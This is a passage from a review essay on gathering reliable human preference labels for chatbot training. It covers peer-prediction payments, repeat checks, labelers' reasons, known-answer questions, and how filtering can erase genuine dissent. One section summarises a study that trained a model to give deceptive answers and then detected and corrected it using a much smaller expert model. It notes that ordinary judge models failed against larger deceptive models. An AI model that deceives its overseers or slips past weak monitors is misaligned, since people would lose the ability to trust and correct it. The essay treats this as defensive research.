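So people can learn from the payments without understanding them, but the evidence comes from a small group that the researchers compared with people from an earlier experiment. The group also had an easy pattern to learn, which was that claiming to know an unfamiliar name lost money. Contested comparisons have no such pattern. Showing labelers their scores would also reveal which answers were more common than expected, and could encourage them to follow the crowd on similar comparisons.

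Lehmann considers the truth claim potentially deceptive, because researchers can't be sure that the theory's conditions hold. He cites one study, by Zhou and colleagues (2019), in which honest answers did not earn the most. If the claim is false, someone who takes a single survey may never find out, but a labeler who judges thousands of comparisons has time to notice and may then distrust the developer's other instructions. Lehmann still concludes that the claim reliably improves accuracy, but he wrote this before Neville and Williams published their result.

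### Peer prediction with people

Researchers have tested peer prediction payments on people less often, though they have usually explained the payments better. Alice Gao and colleagues ran an early test in 2014, two years before the proof about easy cues. As Lehmann describes it, people on Mechanical Turk played a repeated game in which each player received one of two private signals and reported one of two answers. The researchers showed players what every combination of reports would pay. Players soon found they could earn more by coordinating on reports that ignored their signals. A comparison group on fixed pay reported more honestly.

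The game made coordination unusually easy because each round had only four possible outcomes and players had many rounds to learn. Ordinary labeling is less transparent. Honest reports also took no effort in the game, whereas labelers may have to read long responses, and fixed pay gives them no reason to do so. Still, the experiment shows that people will find the profitable dishonest equilibrium if they can see it from the payments, and that adding an incentive can make honest people less honest.

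Later results were somewhat better. Radanovic and colleagues (2016) used a version of the peer truth serum when students graded one another's work, and Timko and colleagues (2023) used one for online surveys. Both teams explained the method's basic idea to participants and found small but significant improvements in data quality.

The best evidence on effort comes from Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), who tested *peer betting*, a scheme in which people in effect bet on how many others will give an answer. Participants had to work out which of two boxes of marbles the researchers had chosen. They could guess immediately or first do an unpaid task to see a marble from the chosen box. People on peer betting did more of these tasks than people on flat pay, but fewer than people who bet on the correct answer. Participants who did more tasks were also more accurate.

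This result matters for careless labels because the extra task plays the same role as reading a response. It shows that a payment can encourage effort without being based on the right answer, even when the researchers explain the rewards fully and don't tell people to be honest. In a second study, 10% more people admitted to breaking infection-control guidance when peer betting was used. However, people said they understood the survey less well, and a separate experiment with a very similar scheme found no effect on honesty.

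### Language models as respondents

A developer can use BTS to combine language models' answers, or use the score directly as the reward during training. Neither use depends on trust in a promised payment. These studies are useful to developers who replace some labelers with models, but they provide little evidence about how people respond to incentives.

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (2026), Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items and compared several versions of BTS with a majority vote. Every version was about one percentage point (roughly nine items) less accurate than the majority vote. A smaller test on 150 general questions gave the same pattern. BTS did reduce the average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy by 21% to 32%.

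Liu attributes the lower accuracy partly to the models' shared training data. If four models have learned the same misconception, each provides little independent evidence about it. The models' stated confidence is also a poor substitute for the coherent beliefs the theory assumes.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction instead. Their method scores one model's answer by how much it helps a separate "expert" model predict another model's answer:

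$$\text{score} = \ln P(\text{other answer} \mid \text{this answer}) - \ln P(\text{other answer})$$

If the expert gives the other answer a 20% chance at first and a 40% chance after reading the answer being scored, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. An answer that makes the expert's prediction worse gets a negative score.

The researchers took about 37,000 questions from subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine, and hid the known answers from the method. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using an expert about one-sixtieth its size. This restored most of the model's lost accuracy, and worked better than asking a judge model of nearly the same size as the trained model to rate the answers.

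The method also identified deceptive models more than 100 times the expert's size. Ordinary judge models did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size.

These results are strong for questions with right answers, but the answers used for training came from four copies of one model, only one of which was told to deceive. The unusual answer was therefore generally the bad one. On a contested question, an honest minority answer might also make the expert worse at predicting the others, and the method would then train models not to give it. Qiu and colleagues show that honesty remains approximately optimal when models start from somewhat different beliefs, given enough models and experts, but they don't test differences in values.

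The BTS training by Mytsyk and colleagues, described earlier, made one model less likely to change its answers under pressure from a user on a test of 100 questions. The model's accuracy under pressure also rose from 80% to 93%. Only one of the other four models they tried improved significantly on the same test, and the researchers had used the correct answers to choose which version of that model to keep.

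They also trained the main model on parts of the score, which gives another view of the ingredients:

| Reward during training | Change in how often the model gave in, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Full BTS score | −19 |
| Prediction score only | −14 |
| Information score only | +24 |
| Peer truth serum, without predictions | −15 |
| Correct answers | −18 |

The information score's failure when used alone makes sense, because without a reward for accurate predictions, the model could make its answers look surprisingly common by predicting badly. It ended up giving nearly the same answer to everything. The prediction score's success is harder to explain, because that score doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have helped by telling the model it would be rewarded for answers that were more common than expected. If so, part of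 the effect came from the instructions, as it apparently did with people.

BTS used no correct answers, yet it reduced the problem almost as much as a simpler method that trained on examples with correct answers. The simpler method used about one-eightieth as much compute, so BTS is most useful here when correct answers are scarce.

### What the experiments measured

None of these experiments tested whether the methods separate mistakes from genuine disagreement in preference labels. Most either measured something with one correct answer or examined only how a group's answers changed.

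| Study | Outcome | Could the researchers check individual answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec | Claims to recognize invented items, and votes on a donation | Yes for invented items, no for votes |
| Frank and colleagues | Reported coin flips and dice rolls, and requested fees | No, only the group's coin flips and dice rolls |
| Schoenegger and Verheyen | Changes in answers to philosophical questions | No |
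| Neville and Williams | Agreement with undesirable statements | No |
| Liu | Accuracy and confidence in code review | Yes |
| Qiu and colleagues | Accuracy, and detection of deceptive models | Yes |
| Mytsyk and colleagues | Changes to true-or-false answers under pressure | Yes |

A change in the group's answers is hard to interpret on a contested question. Suppose 30 of 100 labelers on ordinary pay prefer response B in the pet comparison, and 10 of those 30 have misread it. Support for B would fall to 20 if BTS led those 10 to read carefully and switch to A, but also if it led 10 sincere dissenters to choose A out of fear.

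An experiment could test whether BTS reduces mistakes or suppresses dissent by randomly assigning labelers to BTS or ordinary pay. After paying them in full, so that their answers couldn't affect their pay, the experimenters would ask them to reread the comparison and say privately whether they stood by their original choice. If BTS reduced mistakes, fewer labelers in the BTS group would withdraw their choice of B. If it suppressed dissent, more labelers in that group who chose A would say they had really preferred B.

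## Checking labels with repeats, reasons and known answers

Developers can check labels directly, without a payment formula, by repeating questions, asking labelers for their reasons, and including questions with known answers. These checks don't require a common prior or trust in an algorithm. But each one misses some kinds of mistake, and several can also lead developers to discard genuine disagreement.

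### What a repeat can detect

Chew and colleagues divide labeling error into three parts: the difficulty of the item, the labeler's stable tendencies, and momentary slips. Asking the same question twice can reveal a slip but not a stable error. In one of their illustrations, a labeler accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then later rejects the same claim. In another, a labeler without medical knowledge twice rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures.

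The developer should swap the positions of the two responses before the repeat. Otherwise, someone who always clicks the left button looks perfectly consistent. Like the payment methods, this check doesn't expose labelers who choose by length or copy a chatbot.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each labeler's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per labeler. They also recommend putting at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and preferably showing the repeat in a different session. If labels cost 50 cents each, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

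Repeating 20 comparisons is enough to catch most labelers who guess at random. A careful labeler who makes mistakes on 10% of comparisons will give the same answer both times on 82% of repeats, and someone who guesses at random will do so on 50%. If the developer requires 14 matches out of 20, about 5% of the careful labelers fail and 6% of the random guessers pass. Labelers who are careless only some of the time are harder to catch. Someone who reads half of the comparisons and guesses on the rest will match on 58% of repeats and pass about 20% of the time.

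Careful labelers also change their answers when they are torn between two responses. To measure how careful labelers are, a developer should repeat some comparisons in which one response is plainly better, and use those to set the pass mark.

### Changed scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Few preference datasets contain planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. The researchers used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% of 673 were.

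Both figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM contained the same response twice, and the responses in the other pairs may have deserved different scores. A wider search in the same paper found that 55% of about 44,000 PRISM pairs were inconsistent. But many of those pairs probably contain different responses too, because people in PRISM scored several models' responses to the same prompt.

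The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. Three pairs made the same request in different words. In the other four, the researchers thought one request was worse than the other, for example because it asked for a more graphic story about children abusing a cat. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" were differences in the direction the researchers expected.

The three pairs in which both prompts make the same request are better evidence. In those pairs, 17% of labelers' scores differed by more than 30 points. One labeler gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. It is hard to see what value would justify that difference. Still, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Labelers on average scored the first reactor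 request 15 points higher, so some of them may have seen a real difference between the two.

### The 44 exact repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 in which the same person had given the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, two scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted these pairs into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
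| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | An accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache | 89 and 15 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 (32%) | The user asks for a story about chicken and dumplings and gets advice on writing a cookbook | 100 and 50 |
| Measurement artifact, such as not reading the response | 4 (9%) | The model repeats the user's question back | 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | The model agrees that people who lead insurrections are not good people | 63 and 85 |

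A *constructed* preference is one a person forms when asked, based on whatever consideration stands out at the time. The same labeler might find the cookbook advice thoughtful one day and disobedient another. Such scores partly reflect what the person cares about, but may not predict their next score.

The sample is small, and the percentages don't show how common each type is in preference data. The researchers selected only repeats with large changes, so the 44 cases can't show how often people gave the same score twice. Only four cases involved a value-laden topic. The researchers judged three of them to be constructed preferences and the fourth to be a real but unsettled one.

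The researchers also relied on their own judgment to sort the cases. They considered the kind of exchange, the quality of the response, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classed all 18 greetings and thank-yous as non-attitudes because they decided that nobody could have a stable preference about them. But a labeler who clicked without reading could produce the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, which suggests that carelessness isn't the whole explanation. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently, and that they can't observe what anyone was thinking.

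The 57% is therefore best read as the share of large changes on content where a strong preference would be surprising. Some of these changes probably reflected non-attitudes and others careless labeling. A "no view" button would help separate the two, because a labeler who isn't reading may not notice it.

### What filtering removes besides noise

Ghafouri and colleagues report that discarding the labels of inconsistent people in PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, either from harmful to not harmful or the other way around.

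They used a different measure of inconsistency for this test because PluriHarms has no exact repeats. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They then divided that variation by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the person's scores for one theme are about as scattered as their scores for unrelated prompts.

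Next, they repeatedly drew five labelers for each prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, or about 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The reported 18.6% appears to add the two counts together.

Even 11% matters, because the less consistent half of the labelers scored prompts as 13 points less harmful on average than the other half. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data toward permissiveness, but permissive people may only look inconsistent on this measure.

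Suppose a theme contains five prompts about hacking. One labeler thinks AI systems should never discuss hacking and scores all five between 90 and 100. Another works in computer security and gives 10 to a question about testing one's own app and 100 to a request to break into a hospital's network. The second labeler may have read more carefully, but their scores vary more within the theme. Filtering by this measure favors people who apply one rule to a whole topic over people who judge case by case.

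The same could happen with the pet comparison. Suppose a developer drops the less consistent half of the 100 labelers, including 20 of the 30 dissenters. Support for B falls from 30% to 20%, even if every dissenter would have stood by their choice. Screening by background wouldn't avoid the problem, since age, education, politics and similar traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the trained reward model.

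Before filtering out labelers, a developer should compare the answers of those who would be kept with those who would be removed. If the answers differ, repeating exactly the same questions can show whether the second group actually answers inconsistently.

### Asking labelers to judge their own reasons

Asking labelers for their reasons can reveal misreadings that repeated labeling doesn't. If a labeler writes "B gives gentle training tips" when B doesn't, they have misread B, even if they choose it every time.

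The four labelers in *VariErr NLI* read short texts and decided whether a statement about each one was true, false or neither. They could choose more than one label and gave a reason for each. In a second round at least a month later, they judged whether each reason, including their own, made sense for its label. They saw everyone's labels and reasons without names, so they may not have recognized their own.

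According to one text, a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprinted insert. Labelers judged the statement that inserts can cost as much as $5. One marked it true, with the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." In the second round, all four labelers rejected that reason, including the one who wrote it. Another labeler had marked the statement false because the text gives a price of 5 or 6 cents, not $5. That labeler also withdrew their reason, although two colleagues accepted it. The text gives only the lowest price, so "neither" is the better answer.

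The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepted their own reason for it. This nearly matches the definition of a mistake given earlier. Across 500 items, labelers withdrew 221 of their 1,933 reasons (11%), and 129 of the 878 different labels (15%) counted as errors.

Much of the disagreement remained, as the average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50 and many items still had more than one label that somebody stood by. Letting the other three labelers decide instead would have lowered the average to 1.28. It would also have removed at least 107 labels even though someone who gave each one still accepted the reason for it. The choice of who makes the final judgment therefore greatly affects how much dissent a developer can keep.

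The error rate probably doesn't apply to other data, because the researchers chose items on which earlier labelers had disagreed. The second round showed labelers their colleagues' reasons, so some may have withdrawn a label because they felt outnumbered. The method is also slow, since each labeler spent about 41 hours on the 500 items, or about five minutes per item.

### Finding mistakes with language models

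*VariErr NLI* also tested whether automated methods could find the errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious, and the table shows how many of the top 100 were real errors.

| Method | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| GPT-3.5, reading the reasons | 21 |
| Best method based on how a small model learned each label | 24 |
| Labels that the fewest of the four labelers chose | 42 |
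| GPT-4, reading the reasons | 46 |
| Labels whose reasons the other labelers accepted least | 47 |

GPT-4 nearly matched the human judges on this measure but did clearly worse over the whole ranking. Its advantage over the older statistical methods may come partly from the reasons, which those methods didn't use. Simply flagging unpopular labels also worked well, but it's unsuitable for contested questions, where it would flag every dissenter.

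Newer models can do both rounds. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had four open models write reasons for the same 500 items and then score how well each reason supported its label. The larger two, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, wrote reasons for all three possible labels on essentially every item, whereas people had defended 1.76 labels on average. The scoring step therefore had to remove the bad reasons. Llama-3.3-70B gave reasons an average score of 0.85 out of 1 when shown them one at a time, but 0.65 when shown all of its own reasons for an item together. A developer who uses a model as a judge should therefore show it the competing reasons side by side.

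After this filtering, the larger models' labels came closer to the spread of answers from 100 people. Removing the errors the models found also improved a newly trained model more than removing the errors people found, so models may be a cheaper way to find errors. Zuo and colleagues measured success differently from the earlier study, so the results don't show how far models have improved on GPT-4's ranking. Both of the larger models date from 2024, and today's models can probably recognize more bad reasons, but they can also write more convincing ones.

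### Reasons that only sound right

People often decide first and explain afterward. A labeler who clicked B at random can reread B, notice that it answers the question directly, and write "B is more direct." That reason still makes sense a month later, so the label passes review. In the second round of *VariErr NLI*, annotators judge whether a reason supports a label, not whether the labeler chose the label for that reason.

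Checking labelers' reasons works least well on contested questions. A newspaper's price list can show that some reasons are wrong, but almost any choice between a refusal and a direct answer can be reasonably defended. Labelers can also ask a chatbot to write the defense, and the models in *EVADE* produced a reason for every label.

Specific reasons are harder to fake without reading the responses. "B is clearer and more helpful" would fit thousands of comparisons, whereas "B suggests a tap on the nose, which is how we trained our dogs" fits only one. A developer could ask labelers to name the part of a response that decided their choice, and check that the response contains it. This still wouldn't catch labelers who have a chatbot write their reasons, and it would penalize careful people who write badly. The developer should ask a follow-up question about a poor reason before discarding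 the label.

### Choosing questions with known answers

Known-answer questions are a practical way to do the spot checks discussed earlier. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) model a company that can't observe how much care a labeler takes. The company mixes in $n$ known-answer questions, estimates the labeler's care from the answers, and pays a bonus if the estimate passes a threshold.

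Adding questions makes the estimate more accurate, but it also lets a labeler who is comfortably above the threshold relax a little and still expect the bonus. Labelers therefore settle just above the threshold, where the test can still give the wrong result. If they didn't adjust, the chance of refusing a bonus to someone who deserved it would shrink exponentially as the company added questions. Because they do adjust, it shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions. By that formula, going from 10 questions to 1,000 reduces the risk by a factor of about 17. Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred questions.

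They also conclude that a good known-answer question must have an answer that is certain and must look like the other questions. Labelers who recognize the test questions can read only those and click through the rest.

To test the second condition, they recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each person chose the safer response in nine comparisons, two of which determined a bonus of 50 pence. For half of them, those two were ordinary comparisons with clear answers. The other half saw the same two comparisons with an added instruction to select a particular response.

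| Type of test question | Accuracy on the other seven if they passed | Accuracy if they failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison with a clear answer | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Comparison with an instruction to pick a certain response | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary comparisons separated careful from careless people slightly better, but the evidence is weak because even the larger gap, 11 points, is less than one question out of seven. The instructions also sometimes conflicted with the task. One instruction was to select a response that explained how to humiliate a former partner online, although the task was to choose the safer response. Someone who read both responses but overlooked the added instruction would have failed.

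### Why the known answer must not be contested

A known-answer question works because reading more carefully makes the expected answer more likely. The pet comparison doesn't meet this condition, because the labeler who grew up with working dogs will choose B more reliably after careful reading. Using A as the known answer would therefore mark a careful labeler as careless.

Suppose a developer uses 20 known-answer questions and requires 16 correct answers. The developer has accidentally included five questions that are contested in the same way as the pet comparison, and counts the majority's answer as correct. Every labeler reads carefully but still makes mistakes on 5% of questions. Almost all of the majority pass, but only about 11% of dissenters do. If 30 of 100 labelers were dissenters, about three would remain, and support for B would fall from 30% to 4%. The remaining data would look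 excellent, with high accuracy on the known-answer questions and hardly any disagreement.

Liu and colleagues suggest finding candidates for known-answer comparisons automatically, by choosing those on which a reward model is most confident, and then having experts check them. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model agreed with the existing label on more than 90% of the comparisons in its most confident tenth. But a single existing label doesn't show that other people would agree. Reward models are also often just as confident when labelers disagree, so this method can easily select contested comparisons. The expert check therefore has to include people with different values, or at least several independent labels.

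Kraus and Kroll place tasks on a scale from things anyone can observe, such as how often a document mentions the name Susan, to judgments that draw on personal beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. Known-answer questions should come from the observable end, though they can still concern a sensitive subject. For the pet question, a developer could pair a sensible response with one that only repeats the question. Labelers on both sides should then choose the sensible one.

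Questions this easy catch labelers who don't read, but miss those who skim, copy from a competent chatbot, or usually read well but misunderstand a particular comparison. Passing the test makes a labeler more credible but doesn't confirm any of their other labels.

### Inferring care from a stronger and a weaker model

Chatbot companies sometimes show users two responses to their own prompt and ask which is better. The companies can't easily repeat these prompts or know the answers in advance. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose generating the two responses with models of different strength. A user who reads the responses should choose the stronger model's more often than someone clicking at random would.

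They assume that the probability of choosing the stronger model is:

$$P(\text{stronger}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is how often fully attentive users choose the stronger model, and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If $\mu$ is 74%, a half-attentive user chooses the stronger model 62% of the time, and one who chooses at random does so 50% of the time. Over 50 comparisons, a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model about 37 times and a random chooser about 25 times, which is usually enough of a difference to tell them apart.

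Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users whose choices came from a reward model, with some replaced by coin flips. Training on the 80% of users who seemed most attentive gave better results than training on everyone. In one test, the model trained on the filtered data beat the original model 67% of the time, compared with 63% for the model trained on everyone. When both responses came from the same model, filtering made no difference to this win rate, as expected.

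The simulation couldn't test how the method treats users who disagree, because one reward model determined all users' preferences. The main version of the method also assumes that $\mu$ is known and the same for all users. It needs outside information about $\mu$ because a user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive with a $\mu$ of 60%, or mostly careless with a $\mu$ of 100%. Cai and Li suggest estimating $\mu$ from a few dozen comparisons labeled by engineers or language experts, which means judging every user's attentiveness against those experts' preferences.

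Suppose the stronger model refuses risky requests more often, and a user who dislikes refusals chooses it only 40% of the time. Under the formula, attentive users can't fall below 50%, so the method ranks this user below a typical user who chooses at random. The method also rates people as attentive if they always choose the longer response and the stronger model writes longer responses.

Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking the content of prompts into account when preferences differ. A developer could also look for users who choose the stronger model much more or much less than half the time. Someone who picks the weaker model in 40 of 50 comparisons is almost certainly not clicking at random, and may want something that the stronger model doesn't provide. But the developer still couldn't use these rates to tell a careful reader who likes each model equally often from someone who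 doesn't read.

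## A worked plan for collecting labels on a contested question

An invented example shows how the checks can be used together. Suppose a developer wants to know how a chatbot should answer questions about training and punishing animals. The developer prepares 300 comparisons and hires 60 labelers. Each labeler judges 100 comparisons, so each comparison gets 20 labels.

Each labeler also judges 20 of their own comparisons a second time, answers 10 known-answer questions, and makes 20 meta-predictions. If a label costs 50 cents and a meta-prediction 10 cents, the budget is:

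| Task | Per labeler | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 6,000 | $3,000 |
| Repeats | 20 | 1,200 | $600 |
| Known-answer questions | 10 | 600 | $300 |
| Meta-predictions | 20 | 1,200 | $120 |

The checks add $1,020, or 34%, to the cost. The same money would buy about seven more labels per comparison, which would reduce the standard error of each split from about 10 points to 9 but wouldn't identify careless labelers.

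We collect twenty labels per comparison because small groups are easy to miss with fewer. If a quarter of the labelers hold the minority view and each comparison gets five labels, 22% of comparisons will get no labels from that group. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) used simulations to test a method that uses labelers' backgrounds to separate careless labels from disagreement between groups. With five labels per item, the method recovered a minority's opinion 92% of the time when the minority made up 30% of labelers. For a 10% minority, it needed more than 15 labels per item to do as well.

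### What happens if the developer filters by agreement

Unknown to the developer, 36 labelers hold one view, 15 hold the opposite view, and 9 choose at random. The two groups with views disagree on every comparison. The larger group sometimes prefers the refusal and sometimes the direct answer, so nobody can reliably match its choices without reading the comparisons.

If we ignore slips, the larger group's choice gets 36 votes plus half of the coin flippers' 9, or 67.5% of the total. Among the 51 careful labelers, it gets 70.6%, so the coin flippers lower its share by only about three points.

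Suppose the developer drops the quarter of labelers who agree least with the majority. The larger group agrees with the majority on nearly every comparison, the coin flippers on about half, and the dissenters on almost none. The filter therefore removes all 15 dissenters and keeps every coin flipper. The larger group's share rises to 90%, which is much further from the true share than the unfiltered figure was.

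Real filters have a similar problem. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the careless labelers. One dataset was DICES, where 19 of the 123 labelers were careless, about the same share as in the invented collection. The filters worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of labelers. When they removed more than about 5%, the average labels moved away from those of the careful labelers. On the other dataset, a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, no filter told careless labelers from careful ones more accurately than assuming that everyone was careful.

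Giving unreliable labelers less weight doesn't solve this if the method assumes one right answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how often each labeler gives each answer when the "true" preference is A, B or a tie. Such a method could estimate that the 15 dissenters in the invented collection are nearly always wrong, and it would then treat their votes for B as evidence for A.

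### Setting a repeat threshold

Repeats don't have this problem, because they compare labelers with themselves. If a labeler has a probability $p$ of giving the same answer twice, the chance of at least 15 matches in 20 repeats is:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=15}^{20} \binom{20}{k} p^k (1-p)^{20-k}$$

As before, $p$ is 50% for a coin flipper and 82% for a careful labeler who slips on 10% of comparisons. It is about 90% for one who slips on about 5%. The table shows how often different pass marks give the wrong result.

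| Matches required | Drops a labeler who is 90% consistent | Drops a labeler who is 82% consistent | Keeps a coin flipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 8% | 22% | 19% |
| 13 of 20 | under 0.1% | 2% | 13% |
| 14 of 20 | 0.2% | 5% | 6% |
| 15 of 20 | 1% | 14% | 2% |
| 16 of 20 | 4% | 28% | 0.6% |

If the careful labelers are 90% consistent, 15 of 20 repeats is a good pass mark. On average, the developer would lose fewer than one of the 51 careful labelers and keep fewer than one of the nine coin flippers. With only five repeats and a pass mark of four, the developer would lose about four careful labelers and keep about two coin flippers.

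If a pilot shows that careful labelers match only 82% of the time, 14 is a better choice.

The pass mark can also be unfair to one side. Suppose the larger group is 90% consistent and the dissenters are 82% consistent, perhaps because they judge more case by case. A pass mark of 15 then drops 1% of the larger group and 14% of the dissenters, which raises the larger group's share from 70.6% to about 73%. This error is much smaller than the one from the agreement filter, but a stricter mark makes it larger.

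### Five decisions, in order

The developer should first decide whether each comparison has a correct answer. If one response says chocolate is safe for dogs, a vet can settle the comparison. Whether a trainer may tap a dog on the nose is contested. Some comparisons mix a factual error with a contested question, as when the more direct response also contains the false claim about chocolate. The developer should correct the claim before labeling starts, so that labelers disagree only about values.

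The second decision is which check to use. On comparisons with a correct answer, the developer can score labelers for accuracy. On contested ones, the developer should repeat comparisons and ask for reasons, but never score labelers by their agreement with the majority. A strange meta-prediction is only a reason to look again. If the developer wants to pay for performance, mutual-information payments at least don't penalize dissent in a collection like this one.

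The developer can collect the meta-predictions on 60 of the 300 comparisons by asking all 20 labelers to predict the split on each. About six or seven labelers per comparison will have chosen the less popular response, which is enough to compare each of them with others who gave the same answer.

The developer should decide whom to exclude only after this step. Assuming that careless labelers answer at random is a simplification. Fleisig and colleagues found that most careless labelers were statistically indistinguishable from careful ones, and that the ones who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. Swapping the order of the responses on the repeat exposes a labeler who always clicks left, but a labeler who always picks the refusal will still match on all 20 repeats.

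The known-answer questions can catch that person. Five of the ten could pair a polite refusal with gibberish, so that the refusal is better, and the other five could pair a useful answer with a pointless refusal, so that the answer is better. Someone who always picks the refusal gets five right and fails if the pass mark is eight. With that pass mark, someone who guesses at random passes about 5% of the time, and a careful labeler who slips on 5% of questions fails about 1% of the time.

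The developer could exclude labelers who fail both tests. On average, this would remove eight of the nine coin flippers and almost no careful labelers. About two people would fail only one test, and the developer could ask them to explain a few of their choices.

The fourth decision is which comparisons to rewrite. Each comparison gets only about four repeats, so the developer shouldn't read much into a single switch. Even if careful labelers are 90% consistent, at least one of four will switch on 34% of comparisons. Two or more will switch on only about 5%, so those comparisons are worth reading. The developer should also check whether the labelers' reasons show that they read the question differently. After rewriting a comparison, the developer has to collect new labels for it, because labelers gave the old ones in answer to a different question.

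Finally, if labelers pass the checks, understand the question and still disagree, the developer should keep the split in their labels. Among the 51 careful labelers, two people disagree on about 44% of comparisons, while one person changes their answer on about 10%. Most of this disagreement therefore reflects lasting differences between people.

Unstable answers can also be worth keeping. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, but they accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a real, weak preference for it. The developer could record both of that person's answers instead of forcing a choice.

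### Training on the labels that remain

After the developer excludes labelers who answer at random, an average comparison has 17 labels, split 12 to 5. The developer can train on the majority answer, on the proportions, or on all 17 votes. Keeping the split has mostly worked better in recent experiments, although few of them used preference data.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compares small classifiers trained on the majority label with ones trained on the full split of labels, using three datasets that cover ambiguous images, politeness, and whether one sentence follows from another. Training on the split left accuracy about the same on two datasets and raised it from 51.8% to 55.3% on the third. It also brought the models' predictions closer to the human split on all three. The paper reports an average improvement of 32% in this closeness, but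 its detailed results show 32% for the images and only 13% and 16% for the text datasets.

With few labels per item, showing the model one vote at a time may work better than training on the proportions. In the example above, A would be the answer on 12 passes through the data and B on 5. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) tested this on images. With 10 votes per image, training on one vote at a time matched the full human split somewhat better than training on the proportions (an error of 0.54 compared with 0.58). With all the votes available, the two methods did about equally well, and both clearly beat majority voting (an error of about 0.5 compared with 0.73).

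In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to chatbot training. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender, with about three people per response. They then fine-tuned seven language models to be less toxic, handling disagreement in five ways.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
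|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| First person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Extra training data probably isn't the main reason, since averaging leaves only one rating per response and did nearly as well. The poor result for requiring full agreement is less informative, because people disagreed on 85% of the responses and that method had very little data left.

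Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the models represented dissenters better. Another AI model scored the toxicity, so the experiment measured progress toward one standard. On a contested question, the developer would need to ask people on each side whether the model's answers had improved.

Keeping every label also doesn't help much if the reward model can't represent disagreement. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues' standard reward models predicted individual labels correctly 64.8% of the time when trained on all labels and 66.3% when trained on majority labels. A developer who pays for 20 labels per comparison should use a reward model that predicts a spread of opinion, like those described earlier.

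The developer should still remove careless labels before training. Ivey and colleagues found that cleaning the labels with their method improved models' predictions of different groups' politeness ratings but made no significant difference for offensiveness ratings. Their method assumes that all attentive labelers in a demographic group would give the same answer, so it can mistake a dissenter within the group for a careless labeler.

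### What labeling programs publish

Some companies now publish data that preserves labelers' disagreements. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries. At least 10 people judged each of about 2,500 sets of responses, and 44% of the labels come with a written explanation.

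The Meta team also found that four responses sampled independently from a model often reflected similar values. It gave people a more meaningful choice by asking one model to write four responses with different values. The developer in the invented collection should do the same, because labelers can't reveal a disagreement about punishing dogs if both responses take the same side.

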